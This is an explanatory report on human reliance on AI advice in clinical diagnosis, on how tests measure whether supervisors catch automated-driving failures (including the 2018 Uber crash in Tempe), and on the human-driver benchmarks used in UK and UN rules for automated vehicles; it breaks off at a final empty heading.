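The self-anchoring score compares how often clinicians kept a wrong diagnosis with how often they switched to the AI's correct one. A score well above 1 means they mostly ignored advice that would have helped.

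In the MRI study, 12 radiologists looked for knee injuries in 120 scans. Their final diagnoses agreed with the AI's in 71% of cases, which is weak evidence that they found it useful, because they would have agreed nearly as often without seeing its advice. The radiologists were right 79% of the time on their own and the AI was right 80% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right in about 63% of cases and both wrong in about 4%, so they would agree in about 67%. Radiologists who started with a wrong diagnosis kept it about six times as often as they switched to the AI's right one (the self-anchoring score of 6.94).

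Agreement with the AI was also high in the ECG study, where 21 medical professionals classified heartbeat patterns. But when they agreed with the AI, both were wrong 27% of the time, compared with 11% in the endoscopy study. The agreement rates alone, 79% and 81%, would have hidden this difference.

Campagner and colleagues also calculated a single score for appropriate reliance, which was 0.28 for MRI and between 0.46 and 0.52 for the others. The low MRI score doesn't necessarily mean that radiologists relied on the AI poorly. When the clinician and the AI are both right from the start, the case counts as appropriate reliance only if the clinician's confidence rises, so it doesn't count if the clinician was already certain. Such cases probably made up more than half of the MRI study, so even faultless decisions could have produced a low score. The self-anchoring score doesn't have this problem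 because it excludes those cases.

### When should people see the advice?

The radiologists might have used the AI more if they had seen its advice before making up their minds. *Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of organising the work in the same four fields, partly with larger groups of clinicians. In "advice first", the clinician sees the AI's diagnosis together with the case. In "decide first", the clinician commits to a diagnosis before seeing the advice, as in the two-step protocol used to measure reliance. In the third arrangement, displacement, clinicians never see the advice. If the first clinician's diagnosis matches the AI's, it stands. Otherwise, a second clinician decides without seeing either diagnosis.

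| Accuracy | MRI | ECG | X-ray | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |
| Advice first | 84% | 82% | not tested | not tested |
| Decide first | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
| Displacement | 87% | 63% | 89% | 85% |

Displacement gave the best results in MRI, X-ray and endoscopy, although its lead over "decide first" in X-ray was not significant. For ECGs, showing the advice first worked best.

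No clinician actually worked under displacement. Cabitza and colleagues simulated it by drawing on the first decisions that clinicians had already recorded. The result is a majority vote between two clinicians and the AI, and its accuracy can be estimated from the accuracy of a clinician (H) and of the AI (A), if their errors are unrelated:

accuracy = H × A + (1 − H) × A × H + H × (1 − A) × H

The three terms are the probabilities that the first clinician and the AI are both right, that the first clinician is wrong but the second agrees with the AI's right answer, and that the AI is wrong but both clinicians are right. For MRI they sum to 0.608 + 0.146 + 0.116, or 87%. For ECGs they sum to 64%, below the AI's own 70%, because clinicians who are right only 54% of the time outvote the AI too often when it is right.

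Much of the gain from displacement comes from asking a second clinician. By the same formula, three radiologists who were each right 76% of the time would reach about 85% by majority vote without AI. The AI mainly saves work. The first radiologist and the AI agreed on 68% of the MRI scans, so a second radiologist would read only the other 32%. That makes about 132 readings per 100 scans, while three radiologists would need at least 200. Real errors overlap more than the formula assumes. In endoscopy it predicted 89%, but the simulation reached only 85%, probably because some videos were hard for everyone.

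A larger study supports combining independent opinions. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, researchers analysed more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that included both people and AI models did best, because people and models make different kinds of error.

More surprisingly, people did better when they saw the AI's advice first than when they decided first, by 7 percentage points for MRI and 16 for ECGs. The ECG figure needs caution because only 44 people took part and different people worked under each arrangement. To reach 82%, people who were right about half the time alone would have had to settle roughly nine in ten of their disagreements with the AI correctly, so the advice-first group may have happened to include the stronger readers.

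Other evidence supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who saw it second scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the parts of the test that mattered most for treatment, the final diagnosis and the next steps, those who saw it first scored 8.9 percentage points higher, which was statistically significant. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 healthcare studies, in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other.

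### Which interventions change reliance?

These results seem to conflict with research on preventing over-reliance, which often recommends making people think before they see or accept advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis classified the effects of such interventions across their 22 studies. Seven found a positive effect on appropriate reliance, five a negative effect and six no clear effect.

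| Effect on appropriate reliance | What the researchers introduced or varied |
|---|---|
| Positive | Making people think first (cognitive forcing), second opinions, greater mental effort, a "deductive" style of explanation |
| Negative | Harder tasks, a poor first impression of the AI, people's assessment of their own ability, domain knowledge |
| None | Explanations based on examples or on features of the case, displaying the AI's uncertainty |

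A count like this gives a small study the same weight as a large one and ignores the size of the effects. Most of the negative group are also circumstances that a designer can't remove, such as a hard task. The table is useful for choosing what to test, but it doesn't show that a given intervention will work in a given product.

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice, a form of cognitive forcing, can reduce over-reliance and still lower accuracy, because people who have committed to an answer also follow the AI less when it is right. If the AI is usually right, they can lose more correct answers this way than they gain by avoiding its errors. The MRI readers who decided first were rarely misled by the AI but hardly benefited from it. Cognitive forcing is therefore most promising where the person is at least as accurate as the AI, or where accepting a wrong recommendation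 does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

People also think harder when they have more to gain. Raees and Papangelis describe research in which people over-relied on AI less when a correct answer was worth much more than the effort of checking. Someone might check an AI's edits to an email to their boss, but not its label for the mood of a tweet. So an experiment that pays a few cents per answer may find over-reliance that a pilot or a surgeon wouldn't show.

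The evidence on explanations is mixed. The 2024 meta-analysis found that neither explanations nor displaying the AI's confidence made a significant difference. The 2026 analysis found that people gained more from generative AI when it explained its output. This may be because a language model's explanation can contain facts and reasoning that help people directly, whereas many older explanations only highlighted part of an image. But explanations can also raise accuracy just by making people accept more advice from an AI that is better than they are. The 2026 analysis found no corresponding benefit when it compared people using AI with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

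Explanations can also do harm. In half of the MRI study's cases, the radiologists also saw a heat map of the parts of the scan that had influenced the AI. When radiologists with low confidence saw the advice alone, every change they made to a diagnosis was an improvement, but adding the heat maps seems to have made their decisions worse. The study had only 12 radiologists, so this may not hold elsewhere.

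### Do the results carry over to real use?

Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, mostly members of the public or online crowdworkers, and ten gave participants tasks unrelated to their expertise. Seven simulated the AI by showing participants outputs that the researchers had prepared.

Using novices could bias the results in either direction. In the 2026 analysis, crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants, which suggests that studies of crowdworkers understate the benefit to professionals. The 2024 analysis found no significant difference between types of participant. Professionals also score higher without AI, which leaves less room for AI to improve their scores but makes it more likely that a professional using AI will outperform both the professional alone and the AI alone. An evaluator therefore can't correct a result from novices by adding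 or subtracting a fixed amount.

People also differ in how they use AI advice for reasons other than expertise, such as their decision-making style. In *Passing the Buck to AI* (Mei, Pang and colleagues, 2025), 810 volunteers judged whether statements about food were facts or myths, and could choose to see ChatGPT's answer. People who tend to leave decisions to others were more likely to look at the answer and reported relying on it more, but spent less time on its explanation. People who tend to gather information carefully spent longer on the explanation. The study recruited volunteers with the question "What is your decision-making style?", which may have attracted an unusual group. A company that tests a system on its most careful users could find much less over-reliance than it would among its ordinary customers.

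Simulating the AI lets researchers control how often it is wrong, but the error rate they choose is often unrealistic. ChatGPT was wrong about only three of Mei and colleagues' 30 food statements, so they changed some right answers to wrong ones to give each participant four wrong answers out of ten. Errors that researchers plant in ordinary cases may also be easier to catch than a real system's errors, which often occur in unusual cases that people find hard too.

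The studies by Campagner's and Cabitza's group avoid the first problem because their participants were clinicians working in their own fields. However, three of the four used a simulated AI, and all four were online questionnaires, so errors could not harm patients. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers usually measured short-term task performance and seldom measured patient outcomes. The Kenyan trial shows that better notes and treatment plans need not make a measurable difference to recovery, although better diagnoses should help patients.

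### How trial design changes the measured effect

An experiment with real professionals and a real system can still give misleading results if it shows them the advice in only some cases. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) examines this using an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decided whether to release arrested people before trial on a signature or require cash bail. The judge saw a computer-generated risk score only in even-numbered cases.

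The usual analysis compares the two sets of cases. It assumes that seeing a score in one case does not affect the judge's decision in another. Raji and Liu doubt this, and propose three ways in which a judge's willingness to follow a recommendation might depend on the others:

- It rises with the share of cases that come with a recommendation, because people prefer to work in a consistent way.
- It falls as the judge sees more "high risk" warnings, because nobody can act on all of them.
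- It falls as the judge sees more of the recommendations turn out wrong.

An invented example illustrates the first of these. Suppose that following every recommendation would raise the share of people who must pay cash bail by 30 percentage points. When a recommendation differs from the judge's own view, the judge follows it 20% of the time if recommendations are very rare, rising steadily to 60% if every case has one. In a trial that shows recommendations in half the cases, the judge follows 40% of them, and the measured effect is 0.40 × 30, or 12 points. If the court then uses the tool in every case, the effect will be 0.60 × 30, or 18 points, so the trial will have underestimated it by a third.

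Too many warnings would instead make the trial overestimate the effect. Suppose the judge follows 60% of recommendations at first, but this share falls by 3 percentage points for every 10% of all cases that carry a "high risk" warning. If the tool gives that warning to half the people it scores, a quarter of all cases in the trial carry one. The judge then follows 52.5% of the recommendations, and the measured effect is about 16 points. In full use, half of all cases carry a warning, the judge follows 45% of the recommendations, and the effect is 13.5 points.

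Raji and Liu used data from the Wisconsin trial to simulate several judges behaving in these ways. Changing how the recommendations were divided among the judges altered the estimated effect by up to ten times for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. Because they built the behaviour into the simulation, it shows how large the distortion could be, not whether real judges behave this way. The researchers who ran the original trial had tested for influence between cases and found no statistically significant effect. Raji and Liu reply that the test looked only at the order of the cases. It held the share of cases with a score constant, so it could not detect an effect of that share.

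One remedy is to randomise judges instead of cases, so that some see a recommendation every time and others never do. This is closer to how a court would use the tool, but it needs many more judges. With only two, a difference in bail decisions might mean that one judge is stricter. Researchers could also show recommendations to different groups of judges in, say, 25%, 50% and 100% of cases, and check whether the effect changes.

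The same concern applies to laboratory studies that make the AI wrong unusually often, if participants can notice the errors. That depends on the task. A doctor may learn within days that a diagnosis was wrong, but a judge who keeps someone in jail cannot find out whether that person would have committed a crime if released.

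## How is a supervisor's ability to catch failures tested?

Unlike the judges and doctors in these experiments, who made every decision themselves, the supervisor of an autonomous system may have nothing to decide for hours, then have a few seconds to notice a failure and take over. Evaluators can't wait for a failure to happen in real use, so they stage one in a human-in-the-loop simulation, in which real operators work with the system under test. European aviation projects run such simulations with pilots and air traffic controllers, and car researchers have published more than a hundred studies of drivers taking over, many of them in simulators.

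### A staged failure, step by step

*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well drivers catch silent failures, in which the car misses a hazard and gives no warning. The simulated car steered and controlled its own speed, but the driver had to watch the road. Some drivers had a windscreen display that showed what the car had detected, where it planned to go, or both.

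The first step is to recruit people with the same training and background as those who will use the system. Wang and colleagues chose 48 drivers aged 23 to 42 who had driven at least 5,000 km in the past year and knew driver-assistance systems. These drivers resemble the likely early buyers of such cars, but the results may not hold for a novice or a 75-year-old. Hentati and colleagues point out that most participants in validation studies of vehicle interfaces are young men.

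For training, the drivers received standard instructions and a practice drive that included one silent failure. This reduced differences in experience, but it also showed every driver that the car could fail.

The system then has to run normally for long enough that the driver's attention settles at its usual level. Some studies allow little time for this. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), the car prompted drivers to take over 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started. A memory task kept them distracted, but boredom and habit can hardly develop in a minute. Wang and colleagues' scenarios lasted about five minutes each.

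On a city route, each driver then met six failures, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. The hazard, or a clue to it, was visible for 8 to 15 seconds. The simulator replayed drives the experimenters had recorded, so everyone faced the same failures, though in different orders.

Finally, the researchers record whether the driver noticed, how quickly, and what happened. Wang and colleagues counted a takeover when a driver turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake by more than 10% of its travel. They treated takeovers at other times as errors, which is important because a driver who brakes constantly would catch every failure. Drivers did not take over in 32 of the 218 events analysed (15%). They missed more hazards at night and more hazards that were hidden at first.

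A takeover does not always prevent a crash. The simulator paused as soon as the driver reacted, and the researchers assumed the driver had avoided the hazard. On average, drivers took over with about 1.1 seconds to spare. That may be enough time to swerve or slow down, but often not to stop.

Researchers who let the event continue need a way to score it. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* and found no generally accepted measure. Many studies use the time to collision, which is how long the car would take to hit the obstacle if neither changed speed. Some researchers consider a takeover good if this time never gets very short. Others object that drivers often achieve this by braking abruptly. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) separately scores reaction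 time, the driver's own rating and the objective quality of the manoeuvre. This seems sensible, since a driver can react fast and then steer badly.

### Measuring situation awareness and workload

Response times show whether a supervisor coped, but not why. Evaluators therefore also measure situation awareness, which is how well the supervisor perceives their surroundings, understands them and predicts what will happen next.

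The best-known method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). As SafeTeam's *Human-Machine Collaboration in Operations and Performance Monitoring* (2025), a guide from an EU aviation project, describes it, the experimenter freezes the simulation, asks questions and then resumes it. A driver might have to say where the nearest cyclist is (perception), whether the car has noticed the cyclist (understanding) and whether their paths will cross (prediction). The score for each question is the percentage of answers that are correct within a tolerance suited to the task. Many researchers combine the scores for all the questions into one, which can hide that a driver perceives well but predicts poorly.

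SAGAT tests what people know rather than what they think they know. However, it needs a simulation that the experimenter can stop at any time and experts who can identify the right questions and answers. The questions may also change behaviour, because a driver who has just answered a question about cyclists will probably start looking for them.

Wang and colleagues measured drivers' awareness with a questionnaire after each event. Drivers who rated their awareness higher were more likely to have taken over. But when they answered, they probably knew whether they had caught the hazard, so the ratings may partly reflect the result. Drivers also can't report a hazard they never noticed.

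Workload is the effort a task demands. For a quick measure, evaluators can ask operators every two to five minutes to rate their workload from 1 to 5, a method called Instantaneous Self-Assessment. The NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, is more detailed. After the task, the operator rates six sources of workload. In the weighted version, the operator also compares the sources in pairs and picks the one that contributed more to the workload. There are 15 pairs, and a source's weight is the number of times the operator picks it. Here is an invented result for someone supervising a car:

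| Source of workload | Rating (0–100) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 4 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 40 | 3 |
| Poor performance | 30 | 3 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 |
| Frustration | 50 | 2 |

The weighted score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15, or about 51. The unweighted score is the plain average, about 43.

A low workload score may mean that the supervisor has stopped watching, because a reliable system is easy to monitor and leaves them little to do. A single rating at the end also combines a long quiet period with a few seconds of emergency. Rating workload every few minutes would separate the two, but each prompt might rouse a supervisor whose attention had drifted.

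### How quickly do drivers take over?

Many studies test cars that drive themselves under certain conditions and ask the driver to take over when they reach their limits. Takeover time is usually measured from this request to the driver's first deliberate action. Liang and colleagues cite a 2019 meta-analysis in which the average was 2.72 seconds, with averages for individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 takeovers reported by four car manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds. This difference is a reason not to apply simulator times directly to real cars, although it may not be caused by the simulators, since the drivers and situations also differed.

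Studies also differ in how far the steering wheel must turn before they count the movement. Wang and colleagues required 10 degrees, but Liang and colleagues report that studies generally count any turn of more than 2 degrees.

Average takeover times are a poor basis for deciding how much warning a car should give, because a minority of drivers take much longer than the rest. In one study of non-urgent takeovers, times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Researchers commonly give drivers 7 seconds of warning, and the studies that Liang and colleagues compared recommended 5 to 15. On average, the recommended warning exceeded the takeover time of 2.65 seconds by 6.0 seconds, leaving most of it for drivers to regain control safely after their first reaction.

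Evidence from real roads also suggests that tests should keep measuring after the driver's first reaction. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers whose cars steered and controlled their speed under supervision. They examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off, so a simulator test that ends at the takeover would miss it.

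Some narrowing is unavoidable, because a car closing on another keeps closing until the brakes take effect. The figures therefore don't show that drivers made things worse or that the automation would have done better.

### Why drivers in experiments are more alert

People who expect a failure watch for it. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) told 24 drivers that the automation was still in development, might cause collisions and needed them to intervene. Each driver then completed eight automated drives of less than two minutes, and the car steered towards a motorcyclist in every one. This design suited a study of how drivers experience control. But a detection rate from such a study would be weak evidence of how often drivers catch failures on an ordinary commute, when the car may not have failed for months.

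Participants learn from the first failure even without a warning. *When Context Dominates* (2026) did not fully randomise the order of hazards, and suggests that an early event may have made drivers more vigilant, and so faster and steadier, in later ones.

The US National Transportation Safety Board cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when a system rarely fails. Yet takeover experiments, like many studies of AI advice, make the system fail unusually often to get enough data. A more realistic design would give each person a long, uneventful drive with one unexpected failure, but Wang and colleagues' 48 drivers would then have faced only 48 failures instead of 288.

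### What can fifteen successes show?

Suppose that every participant catches the failure. The supervisors' true miss rate could still be well above zero, because a small group can be lucky. If the chance of a miss is p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

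The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 15 participants, a common minimum in medical-device testing, the exact bound is 18% and the approximation gives 20%. If supervisors missed 18% of failures, a test with 15 people would still record no misses one time in 20.

Showing that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials with no misses, or about 4,700 with one.

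Testing the same people repeatedly helps less than it seems to. If 24 drivers each catch eight failures, the formula gives a bound of about 1.6% for the 192 trials. But the trials are not independent if some drivers are consistently more attentive than others. In the extreme case, where each driver would either catch all eight failures or miss all eight, the study contains only 24 independent results and the bound is about 12%. The correct bound is usually between these two figures.

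Small groups also make it difficult to compare designs. Wang and colleagues divided their 48 drivers among four display conditions and calculated that they had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between the conditions. They found no significant overall effect of the display on whether drivers took over, but this is weak evidence that displays make no difference.

### Planted failures, pooled studies and models

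Planting failures saves an evaluator from waiting for real ones. Suppose a car fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours. Observing 15 natural failures would take about 150,000 hours of driving, but a simulator can stage 15 in a few days. If supervisors catch all 15, the evaluator can take their miss rate to be at most 18% and multiply it by the car's failure rate, which gives at most about one uncaught failure in 55,000 hours.

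This calculation assumes that supervisors are as attentive on the road as in the simulator and that the planted failures are as hard to notice as real ones. If drivers miss half of all failures once they are used to the car, an uncaught failure would happen every 20,000 hours. The evaluator needs separate evidence for the car's failure rate.

Another option is to pool studies. Two hundred studies with 15 participants each would provide 3,000 trials. But they would involve different hazards, warning times and definitions of a takeover, so a combined miss rate might not describe any particular car. Pooling also can't remove a bias that the studies share, and in nearly all of them participants know they are being tested.

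Recordings from real driving avoid that problem. Wang and Zhou's collection is far larger than any simulator study, but it consists of takeovers, so it leaves out failures that the driver never noticed and that had no consequences. It can therefore show how drivers take over, but not how often they fail to.

Evaluators can also use a mathematical model of how people respond. Wang and Zhou fitted such a model to 822 takeovers in which the driver kept following the same vehicle. In the model, braking depends mainly on looming, which is the speed at which the gap is closing divided by its size. A car closing at 5 metres per second has a looming value of 0.2 per second when the gap is 25 metres, and half that at 50 metres. The modelled driver brakes harder as looming increases, and harder still at high speed or when the gap is short.

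The researchers tested the model on drivers whose data they had not used to fit it. Over five seconds, its typical error in predicting the gap was 1.34 metres when it was given the other vehicle's actual movements and 1.84 metres when it had to predict those too. An evaluator could run such a model through thousands of simulated failures, including ones too dangerous to stage on a road.

However, the model describes people who had already taken over. It can predict how hard a driver will brake, but not whether a driver looking at a phone will look up. Predicting that requires a model of attention built from data on inattentive supervisors. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) notes that the ability to stay attentive varies greatly between people, so a model of the average driver could miss those least able to do so. Running any model 3,000 times also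 doesn't replace 3,000 human trials, because every run repeats the same assumptions.

### When the person supervising the test stops watching

Developers also rely on supervisors to keep road tests safe. On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The car was driving itself, and Uber employed the operator in the driver's seat to step in if it failed. The NTSB reconstructed the last few seconds:

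| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looked down towards a phone |
| 5.6 | The car detected the pedestrian but classified her as a vehicle, and never identified her correctly |
| 3.9 | The car came out of a curve, and an attentive driver would probably have been able to see her |
| 1.2 | The car determined that a collision was imminent, but its design held back emergency braking and relied on the operator |
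| About 1 | The operator looked up |
| 0.02 | The operator began to steer |

The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

The operator had completed Uber's training, which lasted at least three weeks and included practice with pedestrians stepping into the road. The operator had since completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself, and had received a performance award. Yet the operator's phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip, and the operator spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. On an earlier pass along the same stretch of road, one downward look lasted 26.5 seconds.

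Although streaming television was a deliberate breach of the rules, the NTSB called the prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less closely because it seldom fails. A simulator study would probably have missed both deliberate distraction and attention that fades by itself. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes when it hit the pedestrian, much longer than the minute or less that some studies allow, and few people would watch television in front of a researcher.

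The NTSB also blamed the company. Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely checked the recordings, even though its few checks had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in less than a year. About five months before the crash, Uber cut the crew from two people to one. A tablet had made logging events simpler, but the remaining operator now had to use it as well as watch the road.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it again put two people in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. It also relied less on the operator. It let the car brake in emergencies even when braking could only soften the impact, and kept the manufacturer's emergency braking switched on. Uber cut the top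 testing speed from 45 to 25 mph.

The NTSB concluded that the second operator and the live monitoring began to address the problem. Inattentive operators can also distort test results. If a developer measures how often its car fails by counting interventions, every failure an operator overlooks makes the car seem more reliable. Monitoring cameras can help correct this by showing when nobody was watching. They can also record how often supervisors look away over months of ordinary work, although people who expect a chime when they look away will probably do so less often.

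## How good must a system be compared with a person?

A car that drives itself has to be good enough without help, because a driver who has stopped watching can't correct its mistakes. Regulators usually define "good enough" by comparison with a person, and whether a car passes can depend on which person they choose.

### Four possible standards

The average human is the easiest standard to measure, because crash statistics already describe the average driver. But that average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A competent human, who has the necessary skills and uses them, is a higher standard, and the best expert is higher still. A fourth option is a human with tools, such as a driver whose car brakes automatically in an emergency, or a doctor with reference books.

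Suppose that a driverless taxi service has 2.0 injury crashes per million miles. All the numbers here are invented:

| Standard | Injury crashes per million miles | Does the service meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Average driver | 4.0 | Yes |
| Competent driver | 2.5 | Yes |
| Competent driver in a car with automatic braking | 1.8 | No |
| Best professional driver | 1.2 | No |

If the aim is to reduce injuries, a system should be compared with whoever would otherwise be driving. In this example, a service that replaces average drivers halves injuries, even though the best professionals are safer. If its passengers would otherwise have driven carefully in modern cars, it slightly increases injuries. The expert standard makes most sense where an expert is available, and elsewhere it can keep out a system that would have helped.

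Britain's law commissions, which advise on legal reform, considered three safety standards for automated cars. The UK government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) lists them: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, and safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded to the commissions agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed about the rest.

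The second standard is stricter than it sounds. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, equates 220 million miles with more than 250 human lifetimes of driving, or roughly 880,000 miles each. Many people probably drive for a lifetime without causing a crash. But Waymo's fleet covers a lifetime's distance about every two days, and no fleet could do that for years without causing one.

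### The UK's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without those vehicles.

Driverless vehicles that each drive as well as a careful person won't automatically make the roads safer overall. If driverless taxis mainly attracted people who now take the train, the number of crashes could rise even if every taxi met that standard. The government expects an overall improvement because careful and competent drivers are safer than average ones, which is reasonable if the vehicles mostly replace average drivers.

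The Act does not define careful and competent driving in numbers, and the government decided against adding a numerical target, such as a set percentage reduction in collisions compared with human drivers. Small early deployments would not produce enough data to show whether a system met such a target. Collision rates also vary between types of road, and some police forces have had problems recording collisions. Crash figures become available too late to help with the first decision to authorise a vehicle.

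The government instead drafted ten principles, most of which describe how vehicles should behave, such as by obeying traffic law, responding to hazards, being predictable and staying within the limits of their design. The tenth principle comes closest to defining the person in the comparison. Under it, any human data used to judge a vehicle should come from comparable places and from British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. Ordinary crash statistics don't meet that condition, because they include all drivers.

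In government workshops, members of the public also tended to describe good driving in terms of behaviour rather than statistics. They accepted the standard more readily once they understood that it was higher than average. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought it was too low for machines that never get tired or drunk. Companies replied that nobody had defined or measured a higher standard.

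### One cut-in under UN Regulation No. 157

UN Regulation No. 157 describes a competent driver in numbers. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways at up to 130 km/h and ask the driver to take over when necessary. According to the United Nations, the regulation has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties. The text published by UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe, requires the system not to cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". An annex provides two mathematical models of a competent and careful driver to help decide which collisions are preventable. If the model driver would have avoided a collision, the system should too.

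In a cut-in, a slower car moves from the next lane into the path of the automated car. In this example, the automated car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and the other car at 20 (72 km/h), so the gap closes by 10 metres every second. The gap is 24 metres when the other car starts to move sideways at a steady 1 metre per second. Lanes are 3.5 metres wide, both cars are 1.9 metres wide, and the other car starts in the middle of its lane.

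The regulation has a specific rule for cut-ins. It looks at the moment when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking, and requires the automated car to avoid a collision if the time to collision is then greater than:

closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s = 10/12 + 0.35 = 1.18 s

The tyre starts 0.8 metres from the marking, so it reaches that point after 1.1 seconds. By then the gap has shrunk to 13 metres, the time to collision is 1.3 seconds, and the other car's sideways movement has been visible for longer than the required 0.72 seconds. The automated car must therefore avoid the collision.

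The first model driver would hit the other car. This driver notices the cut-in only when the other car is 0.375 metres off the centre of its lane, takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². The gap shrinks by 5.54 metres while the braking builds up, and would shrink by another 3.93 metres at full braking before the cars matched speeds. The driver therefore needs 9.47 metres but has only 8.75 when braking starts.

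The second model driver anticipates, so in this case it identifies a risk as soon as the other car starts to move across, and it brakes 0.75 seconds later. The deceleration is 4 m/s² when the danger is moderate and up to 6 m/s² when it is critical.

| | Starts braking after | Gap at that moment | Distance needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1.53 s | 8.75 m | 9.5 m | Hits the other car at about 12 km/h relative speed |
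| Model 2 | 0.75 s | 16.5 m | 14.1 m or less | Avoids it |

The same collision is therefore unpreventable under one official model and preventable under the other. The specific rule settles this case, but the annex says only that "guidance can be taken" from the models. Where no specific rule applies, a manufacturer would have a clear reason to prefer the model under which the collision is unpreventable.

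### Do the model drivers resemble real ones?

*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested both models on 38 real cut-ins. The recordings came from a US study that put cameras and radar in volunteers' cars, and in every case the driver had narrowly avoided a crash by braking. The researchers reconstructed each event on a computer, removed the driver's braking and let each model respond instead. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

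The first model failed to brake in four events, none of which ended in a crash. In the other 34 it usually braked later than the real driver, by a median of 0.5 seconds, and it crashed three times. In all three crashes the other car was moving sideways quickly. The model has the same weakness as in the worked example, because its delay is fixed however urgent the situation is. The second model never crashed, but it usually braked earlier than the real driver, by a median of 0.7 seconds and by more than two seconds in five events. It once braked for a car that was still two lanes away.

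The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because the researchers chose events in which the human had avoided a crash. The effect is probably small, since only three of the 685 cut-ins they started from were crashes. They also left out drivers the original study had marked as distracted. But two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, and the researchers doubted that the group was especially careful. A model of a careful driver should, if anything, have braked earlier than these drivers did.

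If the driver model reacts too slowly, a regulator may excuse a car for a crash that an ordinary driver would have avoided. If the model is too cautious, it may brake for a harmless wobble and so avoid a later swerve that no person could have avoided. The regulator would then expect more of the car than of a competent driver, which may be sensible but is not the standard in the regulation.

### Where the rules stand in late 2026

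UN rules that cover automated driving in general are close to taking effect. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that countries approved them in June 2026, in two votes because the countries belong to two overlapping agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition.

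The rules under the 1958 agreement are still a draft, numbered 185. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July, and the regulation will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the agreement's 62 parties, or at least 13, object. The June vote was unanimous among those who took part, so the rules will very likely come into force at the end of January 2027.

The new rules require automated driving systems to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but they state this as a general concept. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers must support their claim to meet it with a reasoned safety case, and authorities will also examine the company's safety management and the credibility of its tests. Much will depend on how authorities interpret the requirement. A UN working party was still revising the guidance document in September, according to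 GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, calls the rules a beginning rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

The UK's principles are also drafts. The government published them on 17 June 2026, and the consultation closed on 9 September, according to *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, a summary by the law firm CMS.

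### What crash rates show

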